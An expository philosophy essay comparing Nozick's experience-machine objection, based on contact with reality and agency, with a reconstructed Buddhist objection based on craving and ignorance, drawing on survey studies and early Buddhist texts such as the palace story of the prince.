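# Buddhist and Western objections to the experience machine compared

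## The two objections and the terms they use

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives a person any experience they want while they float in a tank without knowing it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, used it to ask whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Many centuries earlier, Buddhist writers had asked a related question about whether any amount of pleasure can satisfy a person.

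Suppose Ruth could spend her life floating in a tank, connected to a machine that guarantees her good feelings. Nozick would say that she wants to write a novel and have a friend, but the machine gives her only the experience of these things. He would add that in the tank she would be nobody in particular and out of touch with any reality deeper than what people can construct. A Buddhist would say that Ruth takes her craving and ignorance into the tank. As long as she has them, each pleasure makes her want more of it and want it to last, so she stays unsatisfied however good the programme is.

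This report calls Nozick's reason the contact-and-agency objection and the Buddhist one the craving-and-ignorance objection. The Buddhist objection is a reconstruction, since the texts behind it are far older than the machine. If Ruth got the same pleasures from a real novel and a real friend, Nozick's objection would no longer apply. The Buddhist objection still would, because she can crave praise for a real book as easily as for an imaginary one.

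### Simulated and stimulated well-being

An offer of lifelong good feeling can involve either simulated or stimulated well-being. Simulated well-being is good feeling that comes from a made-up world, event or relationship. Stimulated well-being is good feeling produced directly in the brain or body, without a made-up world.

The hardware does not determine whether a person is getting stimulation or simulation. Nozick's tank uses electrodes to produce a simulated life, in which the customer picks experiences from a large library and then believes that all of it is actually happening. A drug that kept Ruth cheerful all day without changing her view of her kitchen, her job or her marriage would be stimulation, even though it needs no electrodes.

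People seem to respond differently to an experience machine and an "experience pill". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2018 study in which Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with the pill, and the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Part of the rise may be because pills are more familiar than tanks, but the entry puts more weight on the fact that the pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. On that reading, the pill raises a separate question, whether someone would trade feelings that suit her situation for more pleasant ones.

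The contact-and-agency objection applies fully to simulation, where Ruth is wrong about nearly everything and does nothing. It is weaker against stimulation, because she need not believe anything false and can still get up and act. The remaining objection is that her feelings don't fit the facts. Nozick made this point in a later discussion, from 1989, where he wrote that we want our important emotions to rest on facts and to be fitting. The strength of the objection to stimulation also depends on the dose, because someone too blissful to leave her chair has lost her agency as well, whatever she believes.

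The craving-and-ignorance objection does not need a false world. It concerns what a mind does with a pleasant feeling once the feeling is there.

### What is good for a person

Well-being is how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers use the word for what is good for someone in itself, apart from what it leads to. This differs from moral goodness, since a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Similarly, a mother who refuses to get into the tank because her children need her has given a moral reason rather than one about her own well-being. Nozick tries to exclude such reasons by supposing that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. That leaves the question of whether Ruth herself would be better off in the tank.

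Hedonism is the view that pleasure and the absence of pain are the only things good in themselves for a person. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure chiefly by how intense it is and how long it lasts. A well-run experience machine would provide pleasures that few ordinary lives could surpass on either measure.

Hedonism is one of the mental-state theories, which hold that only how life feels from the inside affects well-being. On these theories, winning a Nobel Prize can improve a life, but only through the experiences it brings, so a prize simulated by the experience machine would do just as well if it felt the same. Not all mental-state theories treat pleasure as the experience that counts. One version holds that a person does well when she believes she is getting what she wants.

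Desire theories require that a person actually get what she wants. If Ruth wants to write a novel and only seems to write one in the experience machine, her desire is unfulfilled, even though she will never find out. But the simple form of the theory also implies that a person who sincerely wants to live in the machine does well there, which is awkward for anyone who opposes the machine. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

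Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Pleasure can be one of these goods, but not the only one. Nozick comes close to this view in his 1989 discussion, where he writes that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

The Buddhist position is harder to identify. Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, argues that Indian Buddhist texts are compatible with all of these theories. The Indian Buddhist writers plainly thought that ending suffering and developing virtue are vital to a person's welfare. But they did not clearly separate what is good in itself from what is good as a means, so the question of which theory they held has no answer. A Buddhist mental-state theorist can value a mind free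 of suffering, a Buddhist desire theorist can hold that everyone deeply wants suffering to end, and a Buddhist objective-list theorist can count compassion as a good.

Harris goes on to show that the Buddhist account of suffering narrows each theory considerably. It excludes most ordinary pleasures from hedonism and most ordinary ambitions from desire theory, and it makes career and family life doubtful entries on the objective list. Hidalgo disputes Harris's starting point, arguing in *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare* that the Abhidharma, one Buddhist school of thought, does imply hedonism.

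If Harris is right, only the objection that contact with reality is good for a person in itself requires rejecting mental-state theories. Someone who objects to craving can keep such a theory and say that the problem with the tank is the quality of the mind inside it.

### From contact to clinging

Harris explains the Buddhist vocabulary with the example of Ruth, who sees an apple on a table. Buddhists call the meeting of her eye, the apple and an awareness of its colour "contact". The Buddha himself defines contact this way in a discourse set at Ñatika, which appears on the website Reading Faithfully. He gives the same account for the ear and the other senses, and counts the mind as a sixth sense whose objects are mental phenomena.

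Feeling tone (vedanā), which comes with contact, is the pleasant, painful or neutral quality of a moment of experience. It is much simpler than an emotion. Translators have mostly used "feeling" or "sensation", but *Hedonic Hotspots, Hedonic Potholes* (2018) argues that both are misleading and that "hedonic tone" is closer. The sight of the apple is pleasant, and so is the bite Ruth takes, but no problem has arisen at this stage.

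The mistake is ignorance (Pali avijjā, Sanskrit avidyā). On the Buddhist view, Ruth experiences only a series of momentary impressions, such as a colour, a smell and a taste, but she takes them for one lasting apple that belongs to one lasting self and can satisfy her. In *An Analysis of Dependent Co-arising*, an early discourse, the Buddha defines ignorance as not knowing suffering, its origin, its cessation and the practice that leads to its cessation. The two definitions fit together well enough, since a person who believes that apples can give lasting satisfaction does not know where her dissatisfaction comes from.

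Because of this mistake, craving (Pali taṇhā, Sanskrit tṛṣṇā) follows the pleasant feeling. The monk Nyanaponika writes in *Contemplation of Feeling* (Access to Insight) that craving begins with the thought of wanting more. Clinging is the stronger form, in which Ruth actively goes after what she craves and may resent whoever takes the last apple.

In the discourse on dependent co-arising, these steps belong to a series of twelve that begins with ignorance and ends in ageing, death and distress. The translation calls each step a "requisite condition" for the next. Craving therefore requires feeling, but it does not follow that feeling always leads to craving, and the Buddhist path depends on the possibility of feeling without craving.

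*Itivuttaka 44*, another early text, describes an arahant, a person who has reached awakening, as still having working senses and being "sensitive to pleasure & pain", though passion, aversion and delusion have ended. Nibbāna, the goal of the path, is this ending of craving and ignorance. On Harris's account, an awakened person can eat an apple and enjoy it without craving it. They can also call it an apple, much as we call a group of trees a forest without supposing that the forest is something separate from the trees.

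The same holds for pain. In Access to Insight's translation of the *Sallatha Sutta*, the Buddha says that trained and untrained people alike have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings. An untrained person in bodily pain also grieves over it, and so suffers twice, as if hit by a second dart after the first.

A critic could object that pleasure is hard to separate from wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one definition of pleasures as experiences that we want to continue, and Nozick also defines a pleasure partly by our desire for how it feels. If wanting is part of pleasure, an arahant's craving-free enjoyment seems contradictory. The Buddhist answer, as Harris presents it, is that "desire" covers both grasping and plain motivation without greed, such as the Buddha's motivation to go on his daily alms round. An arahant could then favour the taste of the apple without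 needing it to continue. The craving-and-ignorance objection relies on this distinction, which may not be so clear.

An apple experienced in Nozick's tank fits this account. The experience counts as contact through the mind if not through the eye, and the rest follows as before. An electrode that produced only pleasure fits less well, because contact requires an object and here there may be none. The later steps, from feeling to craving to clinging, would still apply.

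All this leads to dukkha, which means suffering or unsatisfactoriness and is broader than pain. In a short discourse on Access to Insight, a website of translations from the early Buddhist scriptures, the Buddha names three kinds of dukkha.

Plain pain (dukkha-dukkhatā) is bodily or mental hurt, such as a stubbed toe or grief.

The suffering of change (vipariṇāma-dukkhatā) attaches to pleasant feelings, which bring pain when they end.

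Conditioned suffering (saṅkhāra-dukkhatā) attaches to whatever arises from causes, neutral feelings included, because nothing of that kind is stable enough to give final satisfaction.

A guarantee of lifelong good feeling takes care of plain pain. The Buddhist doubts that it reaches the suffering of change or conditioned suffering.

### Three questions about any offer

Nozick's tank is one of many offers of good feeling. For each offer, we can ask what verdict follows from each objection, whether the reason behind that verdict holds, and what whoever makes the offer would have to know to act on the verdict.

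The verdict and the reason need to be considered separately because the two objections can support the same verdict for different reasons. Both count against entering the tank. But if Ruth were instead offered a drug that left her beliefs true and let her live her own life, Nozick's reason would be weaker, while the Buddhist's might be just as strong.

To judge whether the contact-and-agency objection applies, the provider must know whether the novel and the friend exist and whether Ruth is the one acting. An outsider can often check these facts about her dealings with the world. The craving-and-ignorance objection depends on facts about her mind, and asking her may not be enough to learn them. On Harris's reading of the texts, a person can seem, even to herself, to be enjoying life robustly despite a subtler, underlying dissatisfaction.

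## Nozick's tank: doing things, being someone and contact with reality

### Two versions of the offer

In 1974 Nozick asked his readers whether they would spend their lives in the tank, in programmes of two years each. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing* (Kawall, 1999) quotes the full passage, in which the customer comes out after each programme for "ten minutes or ten hours" to choose the next one. Nozick asks readers to disregard any distress they might feel just before going in, since a few bad moments count for little against a lifetime of bliss. He also asks them to ignore the question of who will service the machines if everyone uses one.

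The breaks every two years distracted some people from the question. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to students, and 9% of those who refused said roughly that coming out of the machine for these breaks would be depressing. This is a reasonable objection, but a hedonist would share it, so it isn't evidence that reality has value of its own.

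Nozick dropped the breaks in *The Examined Life* (1989). Ruth may still plan her experiences a day or a year at a time, but she is now asked whether she would enter for the rest of her life. She will not remember entering, so she is never disappointed to realise that a machine produced her pleasures. If she finds certainty dull, a random device can choose among experiences she has picked in advance. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines to everyone, so Ruth need not fear exploitation.

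Nozick compares the tank with an ordinary life, not with a life of torture. Someone with chronic pain or depression might sensibly enter it even if reality matters a good deal.

### What the three reasons ask of a life

Nozick thinks that most of us would still refuse, and he gives three reasons.

Nozick writes that we want to do things, "and not just have the experience of doing them". For Ruth to write a novel, something outside her mind has to happen because of what she decides. This demand is modest in that even a bad novel that nobody finishes reading would meet it, though the imaginary masterpiece in the tank would not.

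Nozick argues that we also want to be a certain kind of person. He holds that someone floating in the tank has no character at all ("there is no way he is"), and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". On this view, a good life requires actual traits, such as courage or kindness, and Nozick assumes that a person in the tank cannot have them.

That assumption is doubtful. Bramble (2016), in a survey article also called *The Experience Machine*, points out that the machine need not play Ruth's life to her like a videotape. It could improve the options she seems to have and let her choose among them. Suppose she seems to see a child drowning, believes the river is real and dives in. She has saved nobody, but it is hard to deny that she was brave. If so, being someone depends on real choices, and a well-designed tank could allow them.

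The remark about suicide has led to a more literal worry. Christopher Belshaw argues that the machine could not make an ordinary person believe that she rivals Proust or runs up mountains without changing her mind so much that she would no longer be the same person. There would then be no answer to what is good for Ruth in the tank, because she would not be there. Bramble replies to a simpler version of this worry, that erasing the memory of plugging in ends the old self. Someone could connect Ruth while she slept, so that there was no such memory to erase, and the tank would still not seem the best life for her.

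Nozick's remaining reason is contact with reality. In 1974 he complains that the tank confines us to a world made by people. He points out that traditional religious believers and enthusiasts for psychedelic drugs, who agree on little else, both care about reaching something deeper than the everyday. In the 1989 book he puts less emphasis on depth and wants our beliefs, evaluations and emotions to be about what is actually outside us, and he wants us to respond to it and change it. For Ruth this means that she must be roughly right about her situation, and that some of what she meets must come from outside anybody's programme. A Buddhist could draw on the Abhidharma to reply that ordinary people already fail this test.

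A life can meet some of these demands without meeting the others. A prisoner in a bare cell has ample contact with reality but almost nothing to do. Ruth, in a tank that lets her make her own choices, may be someone without accomplishing anything. Nozick's tank is supposed to fail all three demands, which makes it a powerful example but a poor guide to how much each one matters.

### From refusing the tank to a theory of well-being

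Even if nearly everyone refused to enter the machine, it would be hasty to conclude that reality is good for people and that mental-state theories are false. As Kawall sets out the reasoning, we would not give up our commitments for better mental states, so we value more than our mental states, and therefore there is more to our well-being than mental states.

The last step fails because people value many things besides their own well-being. Kawall describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The soldier cares more about their lives than his own welfare, and we admire him for giving up his own good. That admiration would make no sense if getting what he valued were automatically good for him. Kawall also imagines a stamp collector who treasures a rare Penny Black for its own sake, but the hobby may benefit him only through the pleasure it gives him and the patience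 he develops.

*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) traces the mistake to Nozick's use of the word "matter" in two senses. When someone says it matters to her whether it rains, she means that she has hopes about the weather. When someone says that philosophy is all that matters in life, he may mean that a person's well-being consists in doing philosophy. Nozick's thought experiment supports the claim that reality matters in the first sense, but he needs the second, stronger sense to refute hedonism.

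The fact that most people value something also does not show that it is good for everyone. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone with no interest in money is mistaken about her own good.

Kawall doubts that our refusal has much to do with the machine. If Ruth could have an extremely happy and productive life in another country, but only by never seeing her family or friends again, she would probably refuse, even though everything about the new life would be real. In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) says she would refuse the tank because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, and she thinks that wanting to know is part of loving them. She would want this knowledge whether or not it was good for her.

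A better argument treats the refusal as something to explain. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the first half. The vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation, on this argument, is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The second half of the argument is that so many people care about reality in this way because it really is good for a person in itself. Such an inference can be reasonable without being certain, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. It loses its force if someone offers a better explanation at either stage.

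At the first stage, rival explanations for refusing the machine include fear of a breakdown, disgust at the electrodes and dislike of change, which the surveys try to measure. At the second stage, critics grant that we care about reality but explain why without assuming that contact with it is good for us. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about honesty and real accomplishment understood the world better, hunted better and won more esteem, so we inherited their attitudes. Silverstein argues that wanting contact with reality usually makes people happier, which strengthens the desire until it no longer depends on that happiness.

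Bramble asks these critics which intuitions they would keep. The question is fair, since natural selection presumably shaped our liking for pleasure too. If an evolutionary origin discredits the intuition that reality has value, it is not obvious why it wouldn't also discredit the intuition that pleasure does.

Philosophers disagree about whether Nozick meant to argue from our preferences. Fred Feldman reads the 1974 text as making only a psychological claim about what we care about. Bramble thinks Nozick's question about whether we would plug in is meant only to help us see that plugging in would not be best for us. On Bramble's reading, it matters less that fear or habit influences our choices. But a reader who finds the tank repulsive may also misjudge how good a life in it would be, and Bramble accepts that we should take this possibility seriously.

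### Why the argument reaches other theories

Earlier critics of hedonism usually said that pleasure is not the only kind of experience worth having. Hawkins gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who in his last illness preferred thinking in torment to taking painkillers that dulled his mind. If Freud chose well, clear thought can be worth more than comfort. This is a problem for hedonism, but someone can still hold that only experience counts by including clear thought among the valuable experiences.

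A mental-state theorist cannot answer Nozick's argument by changing which experiences make a life good, because the machine can supply any experience, including that of thinking hard while in pain. So if life in the tank is not the best life, no mental-state theory can be right.

Desire theories still have difficulty with people who want to plug in. Counting only well-informed desires does not help much, since someone considering Nozick's offer knows exactly what the tank is and does. If Ruth's desires were all about her own mental states, a desire theory would give the same results as a mental-state theory.

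How serious this is depends partly on how many people want to plug in. Philosophers once assumed that almost nobody did.

### The surveys

Weijers tested the 1974 version on first-year marketing and philosophy students in August 2012. Of the 79 who answered, 66 (84%) preferred reality. He also asked for their reasons, and about a third of the refusers had not accepted the terms of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine would go wrong. He attributed a further 10% of refusals to overactive imagination, because these students found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own grounds for refusing it. Deciding which answers are biased requires a view about which reasons are good.

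Weijers then wrote new versions to remove the biases one at a time. According to the slides of a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), taking out irrelevant details raised the share in favour of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added another 12, and removing status quo bias added 12 more.

In the last of these versions, the stranger, Boris, has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose the machine or reality for good, and will not remember choosing. Of about eighty students, 55% said Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

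One can accept that Boris should choose the machine and still think that contact with reality is good for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, describes a view on which contact with reality is good for people in itself, but enough pleasure is better. Someone who holds this view will say that Boris should choose the machine because so much pleasure is at stake. The 55% may therefore include many people who reject hedonism.

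In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) had earlier reversed the offer by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. When a maximum-security prison awaited them outside, 3 of 24 (13%) chose to leave. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. The answers were much the same as for Monaco when he gave no description of life outside. When he added that life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced so far, 59% chose to stay in the machine.

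The 13% figure has been cited more widely than the other results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the finding for the reversed case without mentioning the prison. But preferring a pleasant illusion to a prison is little evidence of a dislike of change. The Monaco result is better evidence because those students turned down wealth as well as reality. Its 50% is still far below the 84% of Weijers's students who preferred reality, though it comes from a different and much smaller group.

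De Brigard attributes the pattern to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he maintains this view and adds risk aversion as another possible influence. Rowland replies that the reversed case does not remove the bias, because it makes the machine the status quo, so a dislike of change favours staying in it.

Basil Smith offered an explanation that doesn't assume people are irrational. People who left a machine would lose their familiar surroundings and the relationships they seem to have inside it, and it is sensible to hold on to such things. When he told a more varied group, in two countries, that leaving would mean starting life again, 71% stayed. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) takes this possibility seriously and asks whether attachment to people and places should count as a bias at all.

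He had already gathered some evidence in a 2018 study, in which 140 American online workers considered a personal machine that offered far more enjoyable experiences and none of the health problems of normal life. They would meet no real people inside, only improved versions of people they liked. Even so, 42% said they should accept. He then gave 101 respondents the same offer, but told them that their family, friends and dependents had all moved into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. This time 68% said they should accept.

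Weijers takes the difference to show that people matter to us more than reality does. But Ruth's relationships are part of her contact with reality. If she stays out of the tank because her sister is outside it, she is choosing a real sister over a better imitation, and Nozick would approve. The result suggests that the rest of reality, without anyone they know in it, matters much less to most people, though it still matters to some, since 32% still refused.

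The greater popularity of Hindriks and Douven's experience pill fits this reading, since someone who takes the pill keeps her friends.

Philosophers do not reliably ignore the distractions in the thought experiment. Guido Löhr tested them in 2018 and found them only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the case. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had either resisted the scenario or added to it. One philosopher could not ignore her husband and son, and another respondent mentioned that his girlfriend would be sad. These are good reasons to stay out of a tank, but they are not about one's own well-being.

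### Two lives that feel the same

Many things affect whether people would enter the machine, so some philosophers no longer ask that question. In 2006, Crisp instead compared two complete lives. In one, a woman writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The other feels exactly the same to her, but she spends it all in an experience machine. A hedonist must say that the two lives are equally good for her, but most people think the real one is better.

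Eden Lin developed the comparison in 2016. The two lives contain the same pleasures and pains and differ only in how they relate to reality, so any difference in their value must come from that relation. The comparison does not require anyone to leave home or trust a machine. Lin also does not ask what anyone would choose, so the argument does not infer what is good for people from what they want.

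Shelly Kagan describes a similar case that involves no technology. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loved him and that his colleagues and community respected him. He may have been right, or they may all have been deceiving him for their own gain without his ever finding out. His days would have felt the same either way, yet the life in which he was right seems better for him. Hawkins mentions several such cases, including a man whose supposed friends secretly despise him and a woman who doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful.

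The businessman is easier to imagine than the tank, and people have lived lives like his. But the people around him wronged him, and our anger at them may affect how we rate his life. Ruth, by contrast, agreed to be deceived, and a provider would need to know how much difference her consent makes.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer see a similar difficulty in Crisp's comparison. Only the real novelist enriches other people's lives, so we may prefer the real life because it is morally better, and mistake this for a judgement about which life is better for her. The difficulty applies less to Kagan's example, because the deceived man may have run an equally useful business.

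A hedonist might instead try to agree with the majority. Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when a person takes it in something true. The businessman's pleasure in his family's love would then be worth less in the life where they do not love him. But this concedes Nozick's point that two lives can be identical from the inside and still differ in how good they are.

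Rowland tested the comparison by rewriting the story of Boris so that his life would be equally long and happy whichever option he chose. Boris's best experiences so far had come equally from the machine and from reality. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 (just over 90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

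The questionnaire had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is so serious that we can learn little from the study. Rowland reasonably replies that he asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. He adds that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, but almost nobody deliberately ticked the machine.

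The last part of this defense fails because indifferent people did have some reason to lean towards reality. Suppose Ruth is 99% sure that hedonism is true and expects the same amount of happiness from a real life as from a life in the machine. If hedonism is false, the real life is probably better, and if it is true, she loses nothing by choosing the real life. So she should choose reality, even though she thinks the choice almost certainly makes no difference. Weijers and Nicholls call this the freebie problem.

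The problem applies most directly to Rowland's survey, because he asked what Boris should do. Lin asks which life is better, and a committed hedonist can answer that they are equal without giving anything up. But the two questions may be hard to keep apart. When people lose nothing by choosing reality, a slight belief in its value leads to the same answer as a strong one. Rowland's 90%, particularly with the respondents' written explanations, is decent evidence that people give reality some weight, but it cannot show how much.

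### Worlds that people share

The machines in these examples isolate their users. Weijers made this explicit in 2018 by specifying that each machine serves only one person. Ruth might instead enter a virtual world with thousands of others, where they can talk, trade and build things together.

David Chalmers (2022) argues in *Reality+* that a virtual world of this kind is real. On his view, a virtual house is a digital object, made of data as a brick house is made of clay. It affects other things in its world and still exists when Ruth stops thinking about it. Chalmers also argues that people can live meaningful lives in virtual worlds, and that Nozick's case against the machine does not apply to them, because a user can know she is in virtual reality and makes her own decisions as she goes along.

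Suppose Ruth writes her novel in a shared virtual world, where other users read it and argue with her about the ending. She has really written a novel, because a text stored as data is still a text. One of the readers becomes her friend, and that friend is a real person. Ruth's life there meets Nozick's demands that we do things and be someone, and it meets most of what he says in 1989 about responding to the world and changing it.

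Nozick objected in 1974 that the experience machine limits people to a man-made reality, and the objection still applies to a virtual world. But cities are man-made too, and someone could spend her whole life in one without anyone thinking she had missed out on reality. If the objection is that a man-made world lacks depth, it will persuade mainly those who believe there is a deeper reality to reach, as religious believers do.

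Chalmers's argument works better for novels and conversations, which are real even when they are virtual, than for meals, because a virtual meal doesn't feed anyone. Ruth would need to know which of her activities would still be real after the move.

Silverstein mentions Richard Brandt's suggestion that the world inside the experience machine is no different from the one the philosopher George Berkeley described, in which we are souls and God supplies our experiences. If Berkeley's world is real, perhaps the tank's is too, in which case people in the tank are in contact with reality. Silverstein sets this possibility aside by assuming that there is a real world and that we can tell it apart from the machine's, perhaps by what causes our experiences. Nozick also asks his readers to assume the ordinary view of reality.

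Even if everything in Nozick's tank is a real digital object, Ruth's belief that she has a friend is still false. A pattern of data may produce the friend's face and voice, but nobody there knows Ruth or cares what happens to her. The businessman is in much the same position, although everyone he met was human.

The contact-and-agency objection is therefore strongest where a person is alone without knowing it, or wrong about the people she depends on. It is much weaker against a shared world that she enters knowingly. People still disagree about how much happiness she should give up to avoid isolation and deception. Nine people in ten chose reality for Boris when he lost nothing by it, but fewer than half did when it meant giving up most of his best experiences.

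## The prince's palace: pleasure in a mind that still craves

Nozick grants that the machine would make Ruth happy and asks what else she wants. Buddhist writers doubt that what it gives her is happiness, and their best-known example is a prince in a palace.

### A father's plan

Aśvaghoṣa, a brahmin who became a Buddhist monk, tells one version of the story in a long Sanskrit poem. In the introduction to his translation, *Life of the Buddha*, Olivelle (2008) reports that most scholars place the poet in the first century CE, but he argues for the second.

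The prince is Gautama, who will become the Buddha. His father, the king, fears that the prince will leave home to live as a religious wanderer in the forest. In a verse from *Acts of the Buddha*, translated by Johnston (1936), other fathers guard their sons to keep their own power safe, but this king lets his son loose among pleasures to keep him from religion.

When the prince asks to visit the groves outside the palace, officers gently clear the road of anyone old, sick, maimed or wretched. But the gods create the illusion of an old man and confuse the charioteer so that he explains old age instead of hiding it. The prince asks whether he will grow old too, and goes home. On the next outing, the gods show him a sick man. The king reprimands the officer in charge of the road and orders more entertainment. On the third outing, in Cowell's older translation, *The Buddha-carita of Aśvaghoṣa*,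 the gods show him a corpse that only he and the charioteer can see, and the charioteer takes him on to a grove full of women.

There his friend Udāyin urges him to enjoy himself, and lists gods and sages who gave in to desire. The prince replies that these great men died too. Later he watches men ploughing a field, grieves over the insects the ploughs have killed, and asks his father's permission to leave. The king says he is too young. The prince offers to stay if his father can guarantee that he will not die, fall ill, grow old or lose his fortune to disaster. The king calls this ridiculous, increases the guard and sends him the choicest pleasures. In Wisdom Library's *Mahavastu (great story)*, another Buddhist account of the quarrel, the king promises the four guarantees before hearing what they are.

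### The palace and the tank

Ruth has far more control over her pleasures than the prince does, because she chooses them herself from suppliers she can trust. The king chooses the prince's pleasures, and he wants to keep his heir. He loves his son, and has tears in his eyes when he lets him out, but he never asks whether the prince wants this protection. When his son comes home unhappy, the king wrongly concludes that the pleasures were too weak and increases the supply.

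The prince is also deceived differently from Ruth in the tank, because he is right about nearly every particular thing he sees. The musicians are really playing, and his wife and baby son exist. His father misleads him mainly by choosing what he sees, so that he knows nothing of old age. He learns the truth about it from an old man on the road, who is an illusion.

The contact-and-agency objection is therefore weaker against the palace than against the tank. The prince marries, argues with his friends and shows a definite character. Nozick could still complain that the prince is badly wrong about human life, including his own, and that the women who charm him are acting on the king's orders. The prince makes a similar complaint when Udāyin recommends pleasing women even by insincerity. He answers that he cannot reconcile falsity with courtesy and wants only a wholehearted union. But the king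 could meet both complaints by telling his son the truth and letting him choose. If the prince then decided to stay, Nozick would have little reason to object.

### Pleasures that fade

Harris distinguishes two kinds of drawbacks to pleasure in Buddhist texts. Object-related drawbacks come from the things we enjoy, which are hard to get, hard to keep and certain to decay. Subject-related drawbacks come from the mind that enjoys those things, and would remain whatever the world was like.

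The prince's answer to Udāyin concerns the objects of pleasure. He says that he does not despise pleasures and would enjoy them too if old age, disease and death did not exist.

How far the prince would go depends on the next verse, which someone may have altered. In Cowell's version, he says that delight in desire would be unworthy of a wise man even if women's beauty lasted for ever. Johnston thinks that someone later rewrote the line because the original did not suit the Buddha's character. He restores it largely from the old Chinese and Tibetan translations, which agree closely. In his restored verse, the prince says that if women's beauty were everlasting, he would certainly take pleasure in the passions, "full of evils though they are". Johnston calls his restoration very probable rather than certain, and the translation in *Canto 4* gives much the same sense. The young prince would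 accept a machine that kept everyone young on Johnston's reading, but refuse it on Cowell's.

Buddhist commentators mostly reserve the term "suffering of change" for the pain that comes when a pleasant feeling ends. In a discourse that appears in *More on Recollection of the Triple Gem*, the Buddha describes an untrained man who becomes impassioned with a pleasant feeling. When it stops, a painful feeling follows, and he grieves and beats his breast. He grieves because he craved for the pleasure to continue, since pleasant feelings also end for awakened people, who do not grieve this way. Framarin and Harris (2021), in *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, quote the eighth-century poet Śāntideva, who compares his mind after losing praise and fame to a child wailing over a ruined sand castle.

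Harris uses the term more widely, for everything that is wrong with a feeling because it is pleasant, including the trouble of getting and keeping pleasures. In one early discourse the Buddha lists the cold, heat and insect bites that people put up with to become rich, and the quarrels that break out afterwards. In another text, monks hear Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk, repeating "what bliss, what bliss" as he meditates, and suspect that he is daydreaming about his old riches. He explains that as a king he lived in constant fear of losing them, despite his guards, and that his mind is at ease only now.

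### What a perfect machine puts right

Suppose Ruth has a machine that never breaks down. She gets her pleasures by asking, so she doesn't have to endure cold or insects to get them. Nobody can steal them, and she doesn't worry about the power supply because she has forgotten that a machine produces them. The faces she sees never age. Songs still end, but the machine starts another pleasure before she can miss the last one, so she never feels the grief that the Buddha describes.

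Harris makes the same point about Bhaddiya, who might have slept soundly as a king if he had commanded invincible magical golems. His trouble was external, so a good enough guard could have dealt with it.

The machine cannot meet all four of the prince's conditions, because Ruth's body still ages and dies in the tank. But she experiences only youth, health and good fortune, and if death comes without warning, she never grieves over what she is about to lose. A Buddhist who believes in rebirth can reply that her death only moves the problem to another life, perhaps one without a machine. For anyone who does not share that belief, a perfect machine fully resolves the object-related complaint.

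### Fire, bone and embers

Later in the same poem, the Buddha takes a harsher view. Harris quotes a passage in which the Buddha says that pleasures satisfy a man full of desires no more than firewood satisfies a fire in the wind, and that people overwhelmed by pleasures find no relief even in heaven. Heaven is the nearest thing in the poem to a perfect experience machine. By the passage's logic, Harris writes, a roomful of women with eternal beauty would be "the ultimate torment" for someone who craves.

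The comparison with fire is about quantity. Ruth enjoys a good dinner, wants a better one tomorrow, and needs a better one still the day after. In ordinary life she would soon run out of money or good enough cooks, but Nozick's machine can supply any experience, so it can meet each new demand. Her growing craving shows that she depends more and more on the machine, but not yet that she is dissatisfied at any particular moment.

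In another early discourse, a starving dog gnaws a meatless bone smeared with blood. The taste keeps the dog gnawing but does not feed it, and more such bones would not help. A critic could say that the problem is the bone and that a good machine would serve meat. The comparison counts against Ruth's mind only if nothing the senses supply could satisfy her craving.

The Buddha tells the story of the leper in *To Māgaṇḍiya*. Māgaṇḍiya is a wandering ascetic who has called the Buddha a "destroyer of growth" because he teaches people to restrain their senses. The Buddha first describes his own youth, when he had a palace for each of three seasons and spent the four months of the rains in one of them, entertained by female musicians, without coming down. He says he now knows a greater delight and does not envy people who live as he did.

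The Buddha then asks Māgaṇḍiya to imagine a leper who picks at his sores and burns his body over a pit of embers. The heat gives him some enjoyment because the sores itch, but it also makes them fouler. After a doctor cures him, he does not envy other lepers their embers, and he struggles when two strong men drag him towards the pit. The Buddha asks whether the fire has only just become painful. Māgaṇḍiya answers that it was just as painful before, but the disease had impaired the man's faculties and given him a "skewed perception of 'pleasant'". The Buddha says that people who burn with craving are in the same condition. He and Māgaṇḍiya both say that they have never heard of a king who surrounded himself with pleasures, kept his craving and was at peace.

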